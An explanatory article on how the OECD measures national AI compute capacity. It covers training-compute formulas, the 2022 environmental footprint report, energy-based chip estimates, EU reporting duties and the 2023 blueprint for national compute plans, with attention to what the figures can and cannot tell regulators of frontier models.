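# OECD measurement of national AI compute capacity and its use in overseeing frontier AI

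## What AI compute is and why the OECD began to count it

Artificial intelligence (AI) compute is the specialised hardware and software that developers use to train and run AI systems. Since 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has tried to measure how much of it each country has. The purpose was economic. Governments were publishing AI strategies and buying supercomputers without knowing what capacity they already had. During the same period, lawmakers began to set duties for individual AI models based on how much computation was used to train them, as the European Union did in its AI Act.

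The figures that statisticians collect on national AI compute for planning might also help the authorities that oversee the most capable models, since national capacity and model training depend on the same chips. Much of the difficulty in using them this way is that a country's capacity and the compute used to train a model are different kinds of quantity.

### Chips, clusters and what they do

Most large-scale AI computation runs on accelerators, chips specialised for AI work. The most common is the graphics processing unit (GPU); Google makes its own kind, the TPU. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) explains that GPUs are efficient for deep learning, the method behind today's language models, because they carry out many calculations at once. One chip is far too slow for a large model, so operators link hundreds or thousands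 of them closely into a cluster that can work on a single task. Clusters stand in data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and network connections. A developer may own the data centre or rent time in a public cloud, where a company such as Amazon or Microsoft sells computing to any customer on demand.

AI uses accelerators for two jobs, training and inference. Training creates or adjusts a model by running data through it and gradually changing its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but the OECD notes that inference usually takes more in total over a model's lifetime because every use repeats it. The same accelerators can often do either job, as well as non-AI work such as weather simulation, so counting them does not show how many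 are used for training.

### An amount and a speed

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A FLOP total is an amount, like kilometres travelled, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed, like kilometres per hour. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, and the OECD has too. The summary of its 2023 blueprint describes training needs as a number of mathematical operations but gives the unit as operations per second. The difference matters because legal thresholds for models are amounts and hardware totals are speeds, so comparing them requires specifying a length of time.

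Three quantities need separating. The stock is the set of chips in a country on a given date, which a statistician can express as a count or as a combined peak speed in FLOP/s. The use of that stock is the work that all those chips do over a period, say a year, for every customer and purpose; operators usually record it in chip-hours. Training compute is the total number of FLOP spent on one model. A short formula connects them:

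training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in real work. It falls well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for a widely used database of AI models, gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs. When a developer has published no figure, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models, though they are unsure of the best value.

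The same formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers can work out whether a model crosses a legal threshold. In one example, an image generator took 200,000 GPU-hours to train. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

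Someone who knows nothing about the hardware can count operations instead. For a language model in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, in which the software works out how to change each parameter, takes about four. The European Commission applies the rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion is about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

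### One model on one public machine

Few developers publish enough information to compare the two methods, but a Swiss public project did. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, for which the rule of six gives 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The developers' more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or 7% higher. The model ran on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and the main run took around 6 million GPU-hours. Dividing the developers' estimate by that time gives roughly 310 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The Commission's guidelines give a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for NVIDIA's H100, a chip of the same generation, so utilisation was a little under a third. This is within Epoch AI's range, and the two methods agree well.

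The case also shows how much the three quantities differ. The developers estimate that, with overheads, the run would need about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. The combined peak speed of those GPUs is about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, a figure that a national inventory could record. Running at that speed for 90 days, they could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the model used about a fifth of that. A statistician who knew only that the 4,096 chips existed could calculate the maximum, but could not tell whether the chips had been used for one large model, forty small ones or climate research.

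Records of use give a closer estimate, but they can mislead even when a project publishes them. For the successor model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 9 million GPU-hours allocated to the project over its whole duration, but only about 2 million in the logged training runs. The smaller figure leaves out evaluation, test runs, reserved time when chips were idle, some stages missing from the log, and post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Only some of this belongs in a full count of training compute. Treating the allocation as the compute used in the logged runs would overstate it by a factor of more than four.

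The rule of six needs adjusting for "mixtures of experts", a design used in many recent models. Only some of the parameters in these models work on each token, so the analyst must count only the active ones. The adjusted rule is still in everyday use. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses it to compare models but warns that the result is "an estimate, not a measured total", and leaves reinforcement learning out of its own model's figure. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and software adjusts it according to how good they are, needs a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the operations used to generate the answers, run a second, reference model over them, and carry out the training step itself. The first two take two operations per parameter each and the third takes six, so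 each generated token takes about ten operations per parameter. A FLOP total is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which stages it includes.

The accuracy of a training compute estimate also depends on who makes it. Epoch AI, which works from outside the developers, gives its most confident estimates a margin of a factor of three in either direction. The margin is a factor of ten for the next grade and about 31 for speculative estimates. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Developers have the logs of their own training runs, so the European Commission expects their estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

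### An economic body and its recommendation

The OECD was an unlikely body to take on anything like oversight. Governments founded it in 1961 to promote economic progress and world trade, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD audits global capacity to support government AI* (2021). Its 38 members include the United States, Japan and most EU countries, but not China. The OECD can adopt Decisions that bind its members, but on AI it chose a Recommendation, which is a political commitment without legal force and does not require companies to report chips or training runs to anyone.

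The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its short passage on infrastructure calls on governments to foster "a digital ecosystem for trustworthy AI", including "digital technologies and infrastructure", but does not use the word "compute". Two other provisions gave the OECD a mandate for its later work on measuring compute. One encourages governments to develop internationally comparable metrics of AI research, development and deployment, and the other instructs an OECD committee to develop a measurement framework for AI policy. The OECD did not explicitly name "computational and connectivity infrastructure" until it revised the Recommendation in 2024.

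By then officials had been interpreting the principle to include computing power for more than three years. An October 2020 OECD concept note, *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (2020), cites the 2019 wording and proposes a group to measure and benchmark each country's supply of compute. It argues that policymakers had paid attention to data and algorithms but had comparatively overlooked compute. In the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, the economist Saurabh Mishra and Keith Strier, then a vice president at the chipmaker NVIDIA, tried to measure this neglect. The forty national AI plans they surveyed averaged 23,202 words, of which 269, or 1.2%, dealt with compute. Word counts are weak evidence, since a government can commit a large sum in one sentence, but the plans did not generally set out how much capacity a country had or needed.

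Governments worried about a "compute divide", a gap between those with enough computing power to build advanced AI and those without. The OECD's *Measuring compute capacity*, a blog post by the group that grew out of the concept note, describes this gap both between countries and within rich ones. Fewer than 31 countries had a machine on the 2021 Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The United States and China held most of them, and the global south was almost absent. Within rich countries, only a small number of American firms and universities could afford a leading AI supercomputer, and smaller British research centres and businesses struggled to get time on large machines. Governments feared that countries without enough compute would miss the productivity gains from AI. The fear was reasonable, but they had no good way to measure the divide. The Top500 is a poor measure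 because entry is voluntary and the ranking does not separate capacity for AI from capacity for other science.

### The Expert Group

The OECD set up the task force in late 2020 and announced it in January 2021. In VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs*, Karine Perset, who administered the organisation's AI Policy Observatory, said some members were making large investments that were "not necessarily well-informed". Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI who was joining the group, compared compute with electricity and oil, saying that national and international policy on those would be hard to build without measuring them.

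From April 2021 the group met online every three to four weeks. The OECD later called it the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, and has since shortened the name to Expert Group on AI Compute. When the blueprint came out in 2023, the group had three co-chairs: Strier of NVIDIA; Clark, by then a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic; and Tamsin Heath of the British government's digital department. Two other British officials, Jennifer Tyldesley and Sana Khareghani, had been co-chairs earlier, as had Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs a Japanese supercomputing centre. Strier later moved to AMD, a rival chipmaker, and the OECD's *Keith Strier* profile still lists him as co-chair.

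This arrangement was odd in one respect, because NVIDIA sells accelerators and gains when a government discovers that it has too few. But the OECD needed the industry's cooperation, because a handful of hardware, software and cloud companies dominate the market, regard some of the relevant data as commercially sensitive, and had no obligation to share it.

The programme's aim, as Strier (2021) set it out in *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, was that a country should be able to say how much AI compute it has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough. He lists eight policy goals against which "enough" might be judged, among them economic growth, the national science agenda, attracting start-ups and quicker responses to natural disasters. The closest to security is detecting cyber-threats to critical infrastructure, and none concerns the conduct of AI developers or the risks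 of a particular model. According to VentureBeat, the taskforce initially planned to start with machines that government agencies own and run, go on to state-backed national clouds, and exclude military systems, devices outside data centres and the public clouds of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. This was a workable starting point for a finance ministry weighing a new supercomputer, but it left out some of the machines that mattered most to anyone interested in the largest commercial models. The OECD later reversed its position on public clouds, which its *AI Compute* page now treats as the thing to count.

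Lennart Heim, a researcher in compute governance (how to govern AI through the chips and data centres it needs), worked on both kinds of measurement. He co-wrote the guide that recommends 30% utilisation for language models, then helped draft the 2023 blueprint, which Celine Caira of the OECD led. The OECD therefore had a contributor who knew how to estimate the computation behind a single model, but the blueprint's stated aim was still to help countries assess and plan the capacity they needed for productivity and growth.

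## The 2022 report on AI's environmental footprint and what energy data show about compute

The OECD's Expert Group published a report on AI's environmental footprint before it finished its blueprint. This matters for oversight because electricity use is hard to hide. A company can keep its chip counts and training logs private, but a large data centre needs a grid connection, cooling equipment and sometimes its own power plant, and outsiders can see all of these. If electricity use were a good guide to computation, a regulator could learn a lot about AI developers without asking them.

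### The footprint report

The OECD's *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* (2022) drew on experts from the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on responsible AI. The OECD presented it at the COP27 climate summit on 15 November 2022, with a launch article titled *Can AI help save the planet?* (2022). The report used a literature review, interviews with more than 25 experts and a public survey with 118 responses to identify what was already being measured and what was missing, and it included no new measurements.

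The 2022 report separates direct from indirect effects. Direct effects come from making, transporting, running and disposing of computing equipment. Indirect effects come from how people use AI and can be good or bad. Software that balances an electricity grid can cut emissions, while a shopping recommender can raise them by leading people to buy more. The OECD lists indicators of direct effects for each stage of the equipment's life.

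| Stage | Main indicators |
|---|---|
| Production | Greenhouse gas emissions; carbon intensity; share of renewable energy; share of recycled or renewable materials |
| Transport | Greenhouse gas emissions; carbon intensity; share of low-carbon energy |
| Operation | Electricity use; ratio of the site's total power to the power its computing equipment uses; emissions; water withdrawn, consumed and discharged; litres of water per kilowatt-hour |
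| Disposal | Tonnes of electronic waste; recycling rate; share sent to landfill |

The OECD found AI-specific indicators only for the operation stage, and those mostly covered energy and greenhouse gases. For the other stages, the available figures cover information technology as a whole. For example, discarded computing and communications equipment came to about 12 million tonnes, a quarter of the world's electronic waste, but nobody had worked out how much of it had been used for AI.

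Carbon figures depend heavily on accounting methods. The supply chain's share of Meta's emissions rose from 44% in 2017 to 99% in 2020, probably, according to the OECD, because Meta bought more clean electricity, which shrank the rest of the total. Under this kind of accounting, a company can do far more computing and still report lower operating emissions.

Data on water were even more limited, with only a third to a half of data-centre operators compiling and reporting any. Data centres use water directly for cooling and indirectly through the power stations that supply them, and the amount varies widely by site. One Norwegian data centre in a former mine uses cold sea water to help cool its machines and consumes very little water. The OECD cites an estimate that American data centres accounted for less than 1% of national water consumption, but many of them rely on scarce supplies in the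 western states.

The OECD found few methods for measuring indirect effects. Boston Consulting Group had estimated that AI could help eliminate 5% to 10% of global emissions by 2030, and PwC had put the figure at 4%, but consultancies often do not disclose how they reach such numbers. Savings can also disappear when a service becomes cheaper or more efficient and people use it more. Standards in this area have advanced, and CADE's *ITU adopts new standard on measuring ICT impact on climate goals* (2026) reports that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, approved a framework in March 2026 for assessing how digital technology affects emissions in other sectors.

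The OECD made five recommendations. It called for common measurement standards and for more data on countries, companies and individual models. It asked governments, statistical offices and companies to separate AI from other computing, or to use a proxy where they could not. It wanted measurement to cover mining, water and biodiversity as well as operating energy and emissions. It also called for more transparency and for research in a wider range of countries, because experts from rich countries do most of the work while the OECD expects poorer countries to suffer disproportionate harm. Sustainability later became a heading in the 2023 blueprint. Separating AI from other computing is the recommendation that matters for inferring AI compute from energy data, and it has proved hard to carry out.

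### AI's share of the electricity

A data centre's electricity meter gives one total for everything inside, which may include email, bank records, streaming video and a language model. Many of the publications the OECD reviewed avoided separating out AI's share by treating the footprint of data centres, or even of the whole digital sector, as AI's.

The OECD had better figures on AI's share of computing from two companies. Google had reported that machine learning accounted for less than 15% of its total energy use in each year from 2019 to 2021. A large cloud provider estimated that its business customers spent 7% to 10% of their computing budgets on AI, split fairly evenly between training and inference. About 40% of that AI spending went on machines without accelerators, so even a complete count of accelerators would have missed part of the work. The provider asked the OECD not to name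 it, citing commercial confidentiality.

Google's figure is now out of date. ChatGPT came out two weeks after the OECD presented its report, and data centres' electricity use has since grown fastest at sites built for AI. In April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, published *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. It estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year, and that use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%.

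Those growth rates imply a rough upper limit on AI's share. Total use rose by about 70 TWh in 2025. If use at other data centres did not fall, AI-focused sites added at most that amount. Their use grew by half, so it was at most about 210 TWh in 2025, a little over two-fifths of the total. The true share may be well below this. It also measures something different from Google's figure, which covers machine learning, because ordinary data centres run AI too.

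Data centres' electricity use and the forecasts for 2030 now exceed the figures the OECD reported in 2022. The IEA then estimated that data centres had used 200 to 250 TWh in 2020, about 1% of the world's electricity, and a high forecast in the OECD's report had them using 783 TWh in 2030. World electricity use in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres' share was about 1.7%. The IEA's April projection for 2030 is 950 TWh. Its *World Energy Outlook* in November raised this slightly, to roughly 1,000 TWh on current policies, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). In the IEA's 2025 projection, reproduced by REGlobal, electricity use by servers with accelerators grows by 30% a year to 2030, twice as fast as that of data centres overall.

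These are estimates, and the IEA's method limits their use as evidence about chips. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* explains that even current consumption is substantially uncertain, and that server shipments are a key input to its model. An analyst who divided the IEA's electricity total by the power of a chip would therefore partly recover the shipment figures the IEA started from, so the result would not be an independent check on a national chip count.

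Electricity is also a poor guide to how computation changes over time. One study in the OECD's review found that computing in data centres rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. By 2018, each unit of computing took about a sixth of the energy it had in 2010. More recently, the IEA has found that the energy needed for a given AI task falls at least tenfold each year, though people have adopted new uses, such as video generation and agents, that can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

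### From estimates to measurements

At the level of a single model, the usual method looks a lot like the formula for training compute. The ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025), a review of methods, gives it as:

energy = power per GPU × training time × utilisation rate

The utilisation rate here scales power, whereas utilisation in the compute formula scales speed. A chip that waits for data half the time does half the arithmetic it could, but may still draw well over half its maximum power. Two training runs that use the same amount of electricity can therefore differ considerably in FLOP.

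Carbon emissions are a much worse proxy for compute than energy use is, because they also depend on the local grid. To estimate emissions from the energy the chips use, an analyst adds the energy used by the rest of the server, then multiplies by the site's overhead and by the grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour. The ITU gives about 0.05 kg of CO<sub>2</sub>-equivalent per kilowatt-hour for France and about 0.8 kg for a grid that depends on coal, such as Poland's. Suppose a developer's run takes a million H100 chip-hours, at 1.4 kW per chip including its share of the server, in a building whose overhead adds 20%. The run uses 1,680 megawatt-hours in either country, but it emits about 84 tonnes in France and about 1,340 tonnes in Poland.

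The ITU's main complaint is that most published figures for training are calculated from assumed hardware, run time and power draw, and few are measured on actual equipment. Like FLOP totals, the figures also depend on which stages an analyst counts. Most studies leave out the experiments that precede the final run, although these experiments can together produce more emissions than the run itself.

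A year later, the ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2026) lists much the same gaps: reliance on indirect estimates, inconsistent units, and missing data on water and supply chains. It presents prototypes from a competition, including sensors that record electricity and water use while a machine runs. The sensors would be a real improvement if large operators installed them. Another prototype, however, calculates a model's footprint from the chip's rated power, the site's overhead and the regional grid, which is the kind of estimate the ITU wants to replace.

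### What European law requires

The European Union has gone further than the OECD could, because it can require companies to report. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, except those that serve only defence or civil protection. At 1.4 kW per chip, 500 kW is enough for about 360 H100s, so the scheme covers sites far smaller than those needed for a leading model. Operators first reported in September 2024 and now report each May for the previous calendar year.

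In the return, operators report the installed power of their computing equipment, the energy used by that equipment and the energy used by the whole site, along with water, waste heat, renewable energy, floor area, storage capacity, data traffic and a measure of server capacity. Because the equipment's energy is listed separately, a reader could calculate the site's overhead. But operators are not asked how many accelerators the site holds, who rents them or what share of the work is AI. Because the return is annual, a site that ran at 100 MW for six months and then stood idle would report the same total energy as one that ran at 50 MW all year, though only the first pattern would suggest a single very large job.

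Few people can read the individual returns. The directive requires operators to publish information about their sites, except anything the law protects as a business secret. The Commission's detailed rules from 2024 go further and require the Commission and national governments to keep each site's data confidential. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU. This confidentiality is normal in official statistics and probably encourages honest answers, but it prevents outside researchers from using the scheme to find a particular cluster.

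Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes each model's "known or estimated energy consumption", and to give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act's voluntary code of practice limits the energy entry to the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours, and lets providers leave it blank if a cloud or hardware supplier has withheld the information needed to estimate it.

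This energy figure has limited value for oversight. A provider that does not know a model's energy use may calculate it from the computing resources used, which the same file must already state, for example in FLOP. The two entries would then agree even if the compute total were wrong, so officials could detect a false total only from a metered energy figure. Even with a metered figure, nothing in the file links the model to the annual return of the data centre where it was trained.

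### From megawatts to chips

Where an official or researcher knows only a site's power, a simple calculation gives the number of chips it could hold:

number of chips = site power ÷ overhead ratio ÷ power per chip

The overhead ratio, or power usage effectiveness, is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A 100 MW site with a ratio of 1.2 has about 83 MW for equipment. An H100 chip is rated at 0.7 kW, but the processors, memory and fans around it also draw power. NVIDIA rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip, so 1.4 kW is a reasonable, if slightly high, estimate. At that rate, 83 MW can power about 60,000 chips.

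Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption changed | Chips |
|---|---|
| None | 60,000 |
| Overhead ratio of 1.1 | 65,000 |
| Overhead ratio of 1.6 | 45,000 |
| Storage and networking take a seventh of the equipment's power | 51,000 |
| Newer chips that need 2 kW each | 42,000 |
| 100 MW is the capacity of on-site gas generators | 35,000 to 46,000 |
| The site draws half of its 100 MW grid connection | 30,000 |
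| Half of the equipment's power goes to work other than AI | 30,000 |

The overhead ratio is a modest source of error. The ITU gives 1.1 to 1.3 for the largest cloud companies and an average of 1.6 for traditional data centres, and an AI site of this size is likely to be near the lower end. The allowance for storage and networking comes from Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, which attributes 60% of a data centre's electricity use to servers and 5% each to storage and networking.

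A bigger problem is that the "100 MW" in press reports and planning documents is usually the capacity of a connection, not the power in use. According to the IEA, operators often ask for a larger connection than they initially need and fill the building with servers over time. Those that generate their own power from gas must install 30% to 70% more capacity than they use to keep the supply reliable. If the site in the example drew half its connection's capacity, had an overhead ratio of 1.6 and used a seventh of its equipment power for storage and networking, it would hold about 19,000 H100s. The plausible range is therefore 19,000 to 65,000, even if an observer knows which chip the site uses.

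The observer usually does not know that either. The IEA finds that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. A site full of newer chips would hold fewer of them per megawatt but could still do much more computing. A chip count derived from power is therefore weak evidence of FLOP/s unless the chip model is known.

Power data are much more useful for finding large sites. A typical AI-focused data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest under construction in 2025 would use 20 times as much, according to IEA findings summarised by NS Energy. The IEA already uses satellites to track construction on that scale. By its count, the capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months. A regulator could reasonably use such data to decide which operators to question.

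Demand at AI data centres can repeatedly swing by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second, which could help a grid operator tell an AI cluster from ordinary web hosting. But the IEA attributes these swings to both training and inference, and operators are installing batteries to smooth them.

These data do not identify a model because a site's power, like a chip count, does not show how its owner divides the chips among jobs. At 1.4 kW per chip and a ratio of 1.2, the 4,096 GPUs in the developers' estimate for the Swiss model Apertus would need about 7 MW. A 100 MW site could use 7% of its power to train a model of that size and the rest to serve chatbot users, and its meter reading would be the same if all the power went to serving chatbot users. A developer can also split one training run across several data centres, as Google did with the largest of its first Gemini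 models, in which case no single site's electricity use covers the whole run.

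## The 2023 blueprint for national compute plans

The OECD's blueprint for national compute plans, released on 28 February 2023, addressed how much AI compute a country has and whether it has enough. Electricity data can help an official find a large data centre, but they cannot answer either question. The blueprint's original abstract stated that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. By June 2023 the OECD had changed the abstract to say that no country had "sufficient data". The later wording is fairer, because governments could list the public supercomputers they had paid for but had no total that also covered private companies.

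### Two definitions

The Expert Group found no standard definition of AI compute and wrote its own, drawing on eight meetings, a series of interviews and a survey. The OECD defines AI compute as "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that support specialised AI workloads efficiently. A stack's layers include accelerators and the memory, storage, network and software they need to share work. "Specialised" distinguishes AI compute from general-purpose computing. Efficiency refers to time and energy. An ordinary processor can do the arithmetic behind a neural network, but it takes longer and uses more electricity. The group also stresses that needs vary enormously. A large laboratory may need thousands of linked chips, while a student may need only a good laptop, and both count as AI compute.

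This definition describes the technology well, but a statistician could not use it to count AI compute. It has no minimum size or speed, and the OECD includes phones and other devices that run models locally. Efficiency is a matter of degree, so two statistical offices could reasonably disagree about whether to count a server without accelerators. The anonymous cloud provider's spending figures showed that such servers are too common to ignore.

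The definition of national AI compute capacity covers all the resources that "can be used" for AI in pursuit of national policy goals. A supercomputer that spends the whole year on weather forecasts therefore counts in full if it could run AI. Because the definition refers to policy goals, the total also depends on what a government wants. If a foreign company builds a very large cluster and reserves it for training its own models, a planner might leave it out because no local firm or university can use it, but for a regulator it could be the most important cluster in the country.

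### Why the group found no single unit

The OECD reports that an "all-encompassing unit" for AI compute has not been possible because the stack is too complex. FLOP/s, the obvious candidate, measures only how fast chips do arithmetic. It leaves out memory, which limits the size of model a chip can hold, and the network, which determines whether thousands of chips can work on one task. Two clusters can therefore have the same peak FLOP/s when only one is useful for training a large model. A combined unit would have to weight speed, memory and networking, and the right weights differ between training and inference and between kinds of model.

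Even a chip's arithmetic speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes calculations faster but the numbers less precise. The UK government (2025), in the evidence annex to its compute plan, says that developers prefer 16 or 32 bits for training and often use 8 or 4 for inference. Many scientific simulations need 64. NVIDIA rates its H100 chip at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic but only 67 trillion in 64-bit, so a country could report almost 15 times as much capacity from the same H100s by switching from 64-bit to 16-bit figures. Developers also change the formats they use for training. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an American think tank's index of government-backed AI projects, records that a group led by SK Telecom trained a large Korean model in 8-bit arithmetic.

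The OECD considered two ways around the problem. One is to add up the performance of individual machines, but the common benchmarks test performance under narrow conditions that may not suit every AI system. The other is to count machines by class, such as "leadership-class" for the largest and "centre-class" for those below. This gives less detail but would be easier to understand. It would also suit a regulator better than a single total, because it would still show the largest machines separately.

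### Three questions and a framework

Under the OECD's blueprint, a national compute plan should establish what compute the country has, what it needs and how it compares with others, three questions that Strier had raised in 2021. The OECD groups the work under capacity, effectiveness and resilience.

Capacity covers current and future supply and demand. Officials should find out how much general-purpose computing could run AI, how much of the installed supply is available, and which sectors need it. They should then keep checking, because hardware becomes obsolete and new uses appear. Effectiveness covers whether people can use the machines, which depends on having staff with the skills to run them, as well as on laws, research and the terms of access, including price. Resilience covers security, ownership and supply chains, along with the environmental impacts that the OECD had examined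 in its footprint report.

Much of this framework consists of questions for officials, with no method for answering them. The most serious gap is in estimating need. Governments are supposed to derive their needs from their AI strategies, but the OECD offers no way to translate a goal, such as wider use of AI in hospitals, into a number of chips. Instead, it gives two short country profiles. An emerging economy with few data centres might look at how to use the global supply of compute and build a basic capacity of its own. A rich country with large data centres might check whether local businesses can get access to them. This advice is sensible but too general for a finance ministry to use in drawing up a budget.

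The distinction between scaling up and scaling out is more useful. Scaling up means investing in a few large systems that can train the biggest models, while scaling out means buying many smaller ones for teaching and ordinary research. Thailand and Indonesia have scaled out by installing clusters in universities with government support. The OECD had already described scaling out as more about access than breakthroughs.

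A national total doesn't show whether chips are in one cluster or spread across many. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus estimated that a training run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. A government could put that many GPUs in one cluster or divide them among 64 universities, and an inventory would show the same number of chips and the same combined speed. But one university's 64 chips would need almost 16 years for the same run, even if they worked just as efficiently.

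### What counts as domestic

The OECD leaves governments to decide whether compute counts as domestic when a foreign company owns it or when the machines are in another country. It suggests that they could consider compute "sovereign" if domestic law applies to it. This test is of limited help, because a data centre can be subject to the law of the country where it is located while its operator is subject to the law of another.

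A statistician could assign a machine to a country by its location, by its owner or operator, or by its users. These rules often give different answers. CNAS lists a "sovereign" cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 NVIDIA chips. It supports the emirate's government, but Oracle, an American company, operates it. Spain is planning a supercomputer in Galicia for health research, with money from the national government, the regional government and the EU's joint supercomputing body. Counting all of it as Spanish would ignore the European share, and dividing it up would be arbitrary. According to *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Canadian researchers train models on foreign cloud platforms. If Canada counted compute by user and the host countries counted it by location, the same chips would appear in two national totals.

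Most countries would have almost nothing to count if only purely national technology qualified. More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. NVIDIA supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

The best rule for counting compute depends on the purpose. A ministry that wants to know whether its researchers have enough compute should count what they can use, wherever it is. An authority that might need to inspect a building should count by location, and one that needs a company's records must also know who operates the machines. A useful register would record location, operator and users separately, so that each agency could calculate the total it needs.

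### The Top500 as a stand-in

Since no dataset measured national AI compute directly, the OECD used the Top500 supercomputer ranking as a rough substitute. The ranking is based on Linpack, a test of how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations. The November 2022 list included machines in 34 economies. How the leading countries compare on it depends heavily on whether one counts their machines or adds up the machines' measured speeds.

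| Country | Machines | Share of machines | Share of total measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 162 | 32% | 11% |
| United States | 127 | 25% | 44% |
| Japan | 31 | 6% | 13% |

By these figures, the average American machine was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one. The fastest machine, Frontier, was in the United States and ran at about 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Japan's 31 machines together outperformed China's 162.

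Total speed is a better measure than a simple count, which gives Frontier the same weight as the slowest machine on the list. But the OECD warns that ten supercomputers are not equivalent to one machine with the same total speed, because a workload cannot run across several of them. Companies have since split some training runs between data centres, but this requires fast connections and purpose-built software, which ten unrelated university machines do not have.

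Both rankings also share the weaknesses of the underlying list. Linpack scores use 64-bit arithmetic, so they are a poor guide to how fast a machine would train or run a model. One French system in the CNAS index, for example, has 112 accelerators and a Linpack score of about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but that score does not measure its speed in the 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic that AI developers use. Entry is also voluntary, so a company can keep even a very large AI cluster off the list. In 2023 Meta alone bought 30 times as many H100s as the British government obtained for its national AI facility, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023).

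The OECD reviewed two other international rankings, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index and Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, and found that both used Top500 data in their measures of infrastructure. They were not much help as a check on the Top500 because they are likely to miss the same clusters.

### What the experts knew about their own compute

The Expert Group's survey, which the footprint report also used, went to people with some knowledge of AI compute in March and April 2022. It received 118 responses, some of which were incomplete. Of the respondents, 37% worked in the private sector, 30% in academia and 20% in government.

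The OECD asked people whether their organisations measured how much AI compute they had, and 78 answered. Of these, 27% said they had metrics and tools in place, 22% used some metrics but not regularly, 31% did not measure it at all, and 20% did not know. Of the 77 people who answered a question about access, 52% had difficulty getting enough compute and 30% did not. Of the 108 answers to a question about the main barrier, 44% were cost, 20% expertise and 13% availability.

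These figures are of little use for judging any one country, because the sample was small and not random, and only 5% of respondents (about six people) were in Asia. But the survey went to people who knew the subject, and most worked for organisations with more than 250 staff. If many of them could not say how much compute their own employer had, a national statistical office could not expect good totals from a questionnaire until some organisations started measuring their compute.

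### The proposed indicators

An annex to the blueprint lists indicators that the Expert Group was still discussing. The OECD warns that data for many of them may not be public, and that private cloud capacity and the number of hardware customers are likely to be commercially sensitive. The last column below extends that judgement to other figures that companies normally keep private.

| Type | Main indicators | Commercially sensitive data needed? |
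|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters | Processors, memory and power; number and ownership of data centres; benchmark scores; share of supply in use for AI; number and type of users; cost | **Yes**, for use, users and costs at private sites |
| Demand from AI systems | Average compute for training and inference; size of models and datasets; expected number of inferences; trends in chip performance | **Yes**, for most commercial models |
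| Private cloud providers | Their share of AI compute relative to academic centres; rental prices | **Yes**, for capacity; providers publish many prices |
| Private spending | Share of spending that goes on compute, by sector and size of firm | **Yes**, for single firms; statisticians can publish totals |
| Supply chains | Dependence on major hardware suppliers; exposure to disasters and political conflict | **Partly**, for orders and customers |
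| Public spending | Share of ministry budgets; owned machines versus cloud; partnerships and international programmes | Mostly no |
| Skills | Job profiles, students, graduates, researchers and training providers | No |
| National AI plans | Number and content of compute initiatives | No |

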